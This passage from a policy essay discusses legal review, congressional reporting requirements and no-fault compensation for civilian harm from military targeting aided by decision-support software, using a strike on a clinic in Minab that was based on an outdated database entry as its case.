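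Frequent updates need not make review impractical. Directive 3000.09 already requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon only if its algorithms, missions or operating conditions change substantially, and the same test could apply to decision support. In his memo on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth expects lawyers to finish their review within ten days of getting the information they need. That may be too short for a system like Maven, but it shows that the Pentagon thinks legal review need not be slow.

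### The defence bill

Records are of limited use if only the people they might embarrass can read them. The House and Senate have each tried, by different means, to make the Pentagon hand over its investigation of the Minab strike.

The House committee's bill would require the final report within 30 days of its completion, The Straits Times reported. Representative Sara Jacobs introduced the provision. Its weakness is that the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, and in October the department still said the investigation was continuing.

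The Senate committee's version would limit Hegseth to 25% of his travel funds until the committee received the investigations of the Minab strike and three 2025 strikes in Yemen, according to Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). This version is harder to evade because delay would prolong the penalty. However, the public and the families might still not see the reports.

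The House passed its bill on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, and that Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's bill a week earlier, partly over the war in Iran. On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, began the process of passing the defence bill as part of a larger package. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that he told reporters negotiators were still talking and would need to release a text that weekend. As of 5 December, Congress had not settled the bill, and it was unclear whether either provision on civilian-harm reports, or the Senate's rules on targeting records, would become law.

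### Compensation without proof of a crime

Investigations and trials take years and may find that nobody broke the law. In a 2022 article, *War Torts*, Crootof proposed that states should pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, even when the attack was lawful. A tort is a civil wrong that requires compensation. In many countries, a company that uses explosives must pay for any damage to a neighbour's house, however careful the company was. Crootof's proposal would apply much the same rule to a state that fires missiles.

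A family would have to show that it suffered harm and that the state's forces caused it. It would not need to prove what a commander knew, or whether the mistake came from the analyst, the database or the software. In Abdul Hanan's case, it would not have mattered whether Colonel Klein could have foreseen that civilians were there. The Pentagon may currently make condolence payments but does not have to.

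One objection to Crootof's payment system is that an enemy could place civilians near its forces to make each strike more expensive. Some forces already do this for other reasons, and a claims body could reduce what the attacker owes when the defender deliberately put people in danger. Another objection is that governments would treat payment as buying permission to kill. But criminal law would still apply, so a commander who deliberately attacked civilians could still go to prison.

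Whether payments would make armies more careful depends on the amount. Germany paid $5,000 per death after Kunduz. At that rate, 150 deaths would cost $750,000, less than the price of one Tomahawk missile. At $1 million each, they would cost $150 million, or about 0.3% of the Pentagon's $48 billion estimate for the Iran war. Neither sum would worry a government much, but either might worry a command that had to pay it from its own budget, and that command could also do the most to prevent the next mistake.

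### A strike based on an old entry

Suppose a target database still lists a building as a barracks ten years after it became a clinic. A planner nominates it, a commander approves it, and a missile hits it. Something close to this seems to have happened in Minab.

Directive 3000.09 would probably have made no difference, because the missile worked and a person chose the target. Requiring people to press an approval button would not have helped either, since they would all have seen the word "barracks".

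A named owner and a review date for the entry would have been the measures most likely to save the clinic, because the entry would have dropped off the list long before anyone was in a hurry. The analyst would have needed to check new evidence, since renewing the entry from the same old image would only have given a false record a newer date. Legal review of the software might also have worked if it had shown that the program did not flag old entries and somebody had told the planners. More time would have helped a reviewer who could order a new satellite image much more than one who could only reread the file.

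A good log would not have saved the patients, but investigators could use it to determine whether the commander had seen the date of the entry, and so whether ignorance was an excuse. If the date was on the screen, the case against the commander is strong, but if the program left it out, investigators should examine the role of the people who designed, tested and approved the display. Under Crootof's proposal, the families would not have to wait for the investigators' findings before the state paid them.
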